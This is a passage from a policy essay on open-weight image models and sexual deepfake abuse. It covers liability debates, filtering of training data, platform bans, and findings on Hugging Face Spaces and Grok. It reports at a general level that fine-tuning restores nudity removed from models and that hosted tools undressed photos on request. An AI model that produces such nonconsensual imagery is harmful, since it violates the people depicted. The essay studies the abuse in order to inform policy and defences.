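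These details come from press reports. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and in October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still considered it unclear which models were covered. As far as outsiders can tell, the federal government leaves the decision that Farid criticises to the developer. People still discuss banning open-weight models. In November, Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

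Recent defences of open weights concern AI in general rather than image models. Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers in December 2026 to preserve access to open models, citing lower costs across many industries. Hedlin (2026) argued in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should develop safer open models or it will cede the field to China, which makes most of the capable open models.

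Hedlin's argument could apply to images. If people are going to download a model anyway, one trained on filtered data would be better. But this works only if users like the safer model at least as much as its rivals, and the reaction to Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggests they may not.

### Who is responsible when a stranger misuses a model

Suppose a developer publishes an image model. A stranger fine-tunes it on a classmate's photographs so that it produces sexual images of her, and a distribution platform hosts the altered model. Defenders of open release and Farid would ask for the following:

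| Party | Defenders of open release | Farid |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Filter the training data, disclose known risks and forbid abuse in the licence | Build in safeguards before release, and pay damages for harm it knew or should have known about |
| Stranger | Answer to the law on NCII, harassment and privacy | The same |
| Platform | Take down the altered model and any images it hosts | The same, and accept a share of the blame |

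In its comments to NTIA, Stability AI described four lines of defence: the developer, the company that builds the model into an application, the user, and the platforms where content spreads. When someone works directly with the weights, there is no application, so nobody checks the prompts or finished pictures. That leaves more for the developer, the user and the platforms to do.

Both sides would hold the stranger responsible, and Stability AI said that legislators should strengthen the law where necessary. Uploading the model also left an account for investigators to follow, which keeping it at home would not have done. The licence is less useful, and Guadamuz feared that its list of forbidden uses was "practically impossible to enforce" and would turn developers into "ethical police". If the classmate is a child, the images may be child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and the criminal law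 is much stricter.

Platforms can do the most once the harm has begun. Stability AI wrote mainly about social networks, search engines and streaming services, which circulate pictures. A site that hosts an altered model circulates the tool for making more of them, so removing that one file could prevent a lot of abuse, although it won't recover copies that people have already downloaded. Kapoor and colleagues call action against such models "feasible and warranted".

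The two sides disagree most about the developer's liability. Stability AI asked for "ordinary product liability principles", much as Farid does, but it warned against "novel liability rules" that assume an upstream developer can control what strangers do with its model.

Making developers pay for such abuse could be hard on the small ones. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open developers would find it very hard, "if not impossible", to meet a duty to be responsible for downstream use, because they can't see or stop that use. A large company can afford lawyers and insurance, but a university group like the one in Munich might stop publishing. The companies that sell access to closed models would then face less competition. Stability AI gave the EU's AI Act as an example of the danger, saying that until the last weeks of negotiation it would have imposed testing, record-keeping and registration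 on every model, including one that an independent researcher had merely fine-tuned. Legislators then partly exempted free and open-source developers.

Farid's "knew or should have known" test partly addresses this, because developers would not have to pay for misuse that they couldn't have foreseen. A laboratory that published a model for sharpening medical scans would face little risk of liability. Nor could a developer protect itself by avoiding any investigation of misuse, because the test includes what it should have known. In the classmate's case, a developer that released an image model in 2022 with adult material in its training data would struggle to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable. One that had removed such material would have a better defence, even though the stranger might have put it back.

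But Farid applies the test broadly, even to the academics behind pix2pix. If a court agreed with him about them, few image researchers could feel safe. Even a developer who would win in court has to pay for a defence, and Farid has not said which precautions would be enough. Congress could reduce both problems by listing the precautions that suffice. For example, a developer that had removed sexual images from its training data and tested the model before release could then have a case like this one dismissed early.

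## What the evidence says about openness, safeguards and abuse

A law that rewarded developers for removing sexual images from training data would be worth having only if doing so reduced abuse. Researchers can test this only indirectly, because they can't see what people generate on their own computers. Instead, they count the altered models that people upload, the pictures that analysts find and the requests that reach public websites. These counts are also indirect evidence about whether Stable Diffusion's release made abuse worse and whether one careless company makes others careless.

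### Did open release add to the abuse?

In late 2017, Reddit users began making fake nudes of female celebrities with face-swapping software, and online communities then developed and shared such tools openly. Sexual deepfakes and freely shared tools for making them therefore predate Stable Diffusion. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that Stable Diffusion removed the limits of the older tools, which took skill or time, gave uneven results and couldn't place a person in whatever scene the user described. Two of them, Casper and Yew, had already taken a position on the subject in the 2022 post that blamed both OpenAI and Stability AI.

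According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, the victims of fake nudes were mostly prominent women until 2023, when girls in at least nine countries discovered that male classmates had turned their photographs into nudes.

DALL·E 2 is a useful comparison because it came out only four months before Stable Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2 to make NCII of particular people on a large scale, whereas they call the first Stable Diffusion models the dominant tools for this. But OpenAI had both withheld the weights and filtered the training data, so the comparison can't show which precaution mattered more.

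In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported more than 3,200 suspected child abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel searched the dataset partly with PhotoDNA, an image-matching tool that Farid helped build. Outside experts confirmed about 1,000 of the images.

The audit is strong evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence about what caused the later abuse. The suspected images are fewer than one in a million entries, and Stable Diffusion was trained on only part of the collection. A model may also be able to produce abuse images by combining adult nudity with ordinary pictures of children, as Mostaque feared.

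Reports of AI-generated abuse have since risen steeply. In June 2023 the Observatory and Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, estimated that photorealistic computer-generated pictures made up less than 1% of the abuse files in a sample of offenders' communities. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, although Kamachee and colleagues point out that these include grooming guides and nudify apps as well as CSAM. In January 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, reported that it had discovered 3,440 photorealistic AI abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, a 26,362% rise from a very small base. None of these figures is broken down by whether the models used were open or hosted.

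The altered models are better evidence about openness, because people usually make them by fine-tuning weights they have downloaded. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied the names, tags and download counts of models on Civitai and Hugging Face, without generating any images. On Civitai they found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. They also checked 15,349 models based on Stable Diffusion or Flux by hand, and judged that 2,083 were meant to depict identifiable people, 96% of them women.

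A download doesn't show that someone made an abusive image, and some users presumably wanted a harmless portrait of an actor. Uploaders had tagged only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models as "sexy" and 0.2% as "nude", but they had a reason to be discreet because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 14 depicted performers in pornography. The count also leaves out models that people trained and kept private.

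Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. Flux accounted for 61% of the 2,083 models that the researchers identified by hand, although it had existed for less than five months. That percentage is unreliable because they selected models with "Flux", "SD" or "Stable Diffusion" in the name, and uploaders may mention Flux more often. Still, Flux made better pictures and was easier to adapt, and people took advantage of that, so the jump counts against the argument that a new open model adds little marginal risk once older ones are available.

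On this evidence, open release added to the abuse. Nobody can say by how much, because the face-swapping tools would have kept improving anyway.

### Can safeguards work once the weights are public?

Stability AI ran something close to an experiment on this. It trained version 1 on data that included pornography, filtered adult content out for version 2, and then apparently stopped filtering for SDXL, released in July 2023. The company did not say what was in SDXL's training data, so that last step is an inference from how people used the model. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for adult pictures and adult models from each generation:

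| Version | Adult content in training data | Search results for adult pictures | Models tagged as adult | Adult models per 100 other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Yes | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2.x | Filtered | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Apparently yes | More than 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

The search results exaggerate the filter's effect, because few people used version 2 for anything. The ratios imply that Civitai had about 900 non-adult models based on version 2, compared with about 75,000 based on version 1. The last column adjusts for this, and its figure for version 2 is a little less than half the figure for version 1. That is still a big difference for a safeguard that anyone can undo with enough fine-tuning. These counts cover all adult content, including pictures of people who don't exist, so they are only a proxy for NCII.

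Version 2's unpopularity limited how much its filter could reduce abuse. One Reddit user recalled that the community had "abandoned" version 2 because it couldn't make sexual images, and version 1 was still available. The same filter would have achieved far more in August 2022, when people had no earlier version to go back to. This is a good argument for Farid's insistence on safeguards before release.

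Kamachee and colleagues found the same pattern in video. They searched three ordinary and three adult Reddit forums for the names of ten popular families of open video models. Two families, one from Alibaba and one from Stability AI, accounted for 86% of the results in the adult forums but 40% in the ordinary ones. If adult use is a fair guide to abuse, a couple of developers could make a large difference to how much abuse occurs.

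Most developers have published little evidence that they are trying to prevent abuse. Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of a staged release, or of further training to suppress sexual content, in any of the ten developers' reports. They wrote to all ten for more information and got one brief reply. Alibaba reported in a single sentence that it had filtered its training data, but its model still became popular for sexual content. A developer's claim that it filtered its data therefore offers little assurance without details.

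Developers can also train a finished model to lose its ability to depict nudity. With most methods, a modest amount of fine-tuning can restore that ability. But Kamachee and colleagues cite one method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images while still allowing the model to learn from harmless ones.

Kamachee and colleagues reject the argument that such efforts are pointless because dangerous models are already out, or, as Farid put it in 2022, the cat is out of the bag. They answer that many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill, whom even small obstacles may stop. They also point to online piracy, where removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although determined pirates could still find copies. The piracy comparison is only suggestive, and less persuasive than the point about teenagers, because would-be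 pirates can buy a legal version and NCII has none.

Withdrawing a model after release has much less effect. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where feasible, unless someone had added safety measures. In August 2024 Runway removed version 1.5 from its Hugging Face page, the main public source for the model, but other copies remained. Some months later, Hawkins and colleagues put the base model's downloads on Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. Automated systems may account for many of those, but the model was clearly still easy to get. LAION also published a cleaned version of its collection that August, but this could not change models already trained on the old one.

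Platforms have had more success against the altered models. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, partly under pressure from payment companies, a tactic Farid favours. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. But 5,000 is a small fraction of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban probably made such models harder for casual users to find.

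Hugging Face has a further problem because, besides storing files, it lets visitors use models in a web browser through its "Spaces", with no download or powerful computer needed. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces on an AI-generated picture of a woman. Seven of the top nine undressed her on a plain request. Stan notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026) that Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests.

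Senator Maggie Hassan soon summarised the findings in a letter to Hugging Face, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). In a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, AI Forensics had found signs that 3% checked the finished pictures, but no signs that any checked prompts or uploaded photographs. Hugging Face's policy bans sexual content made without explicit consent.

AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces, without advertising them as sexual, to see what people would ask for. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that they received 1,081 requests in a week, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise somebody, and 6.7%, or roughly 50, involved a minor. People turned away by ChatGPT have a reason to try obscure tools, so this sample may well overstate how much of Hugging Face's traffic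 is abusive.

According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards some developers had adopted, but reportedly said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform. About a week after its report, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and finds those able to produce NCII. This does not quite refute Hugging Face's claim, since testing an app is different from checking every prompt, but the company could use such a test to find and close the worst apps. Although other people can download the same models, a Space runs on servers, where somebody can still add the checks that Farid recommends for hosted services.

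Under an Arkansas law passed in April 2025, the state's attorney general may sue the developer of image-generation technology used to make a deepfake if the developer did not have reasonable safeguards. Farid wants similar liability, but he wants victims to be able to sue. A court would have to decide whether a filter that users can remove counts as a reasonable safeguard.

### Does one lax release loosen the others?

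Farid's "lowest common denominator" argument could hold even if every careful company stayed careful. In 2022 he also hinted that a lax release pushes careful companies to relax too, but his only evidence was the timing of OpenAI's decision to loosen its rules on recognisable people.

OpenAI loosened its rules again in March 2025. In *The Democratization of AI Image Generation*, an opinion article for the computing association USENIX, Kumar (2025) describes how the company's new GPT-4o image generator would depict real politicians and celebrities unless they opted out. DALL·E 2 had been built to refuse such requests. OpenAI said it was moving from "blanket refusals" to a narrower focus on real harm. It also had a commercial reason to please users, more than 130 million of whom made images in the first week. But competition from a rival's hosted service could have created that commercial pressure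 just as easily as competition from an open model.

More recently, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, asked six image generators for fake election material in spring 2026, and all six produced some. It repeated the test in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only one company had made real safety improvements. Ahmed (2026) identified it as OpenAI in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. ChatGPT now consistently answered the prompts about election fraud with cartoons. By contrast, Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, and Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images.

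EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) adds that Gemini kept an invisible watermark and that the other three generators changed little. "More willing than ever" is rather a strong title when two generators got worse, one improved and three stayed much the same. The praise for OpenAI may also be too generous. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), published days later, reported that OpenAI's new image generator had illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of NewsGuard's tests.

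Image generators still had very different rules when the Tow Center at Columbia University asked six of them to show fifteen public figures at a protest. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Grok allowed anything, ChatGPT allowed about half of the figures, and OpenAI's video app, Sora, was highly restricted. OpenAI therefore had two quite different policies while facing the same competitors. If the least careful company led the others to loosen their rules, as Farid suggests, those rules should grow more alike over time. However, these tests concern politics rather than sexual imagery, and they can't show why a company changed its rules. Farid could still be right, but he would need something like internal documents or testimony to show it.

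Grok then became the clearest case of mass abuse through a hosted model. In late December 2025, people began using its image-editing feature on a large scale to make sexualised pictures of women and girls. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January 2026, before xAI announced its restrictions. Farid had complained about Grok's lack of limits more than a year earlier.

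The scale of the abuse would have been hard to predict from earlier usage. In November 2025 Kamachee and colleagues had compared Grok's video generator with open models on Reddit. Grok's share of the discussion in adult forums was 0.58 times its share in ordinary forums, while the same ratio was 1.39 for Alibaba's models and 1.04 for Stability AI's. Hosted models' filters also fail, even at companies that try harder to prevent abuse than xAI did. But Grok also posed a danger that a downloaded model does not, because X put the image editor, the victims' photographs and an audience in the same place.
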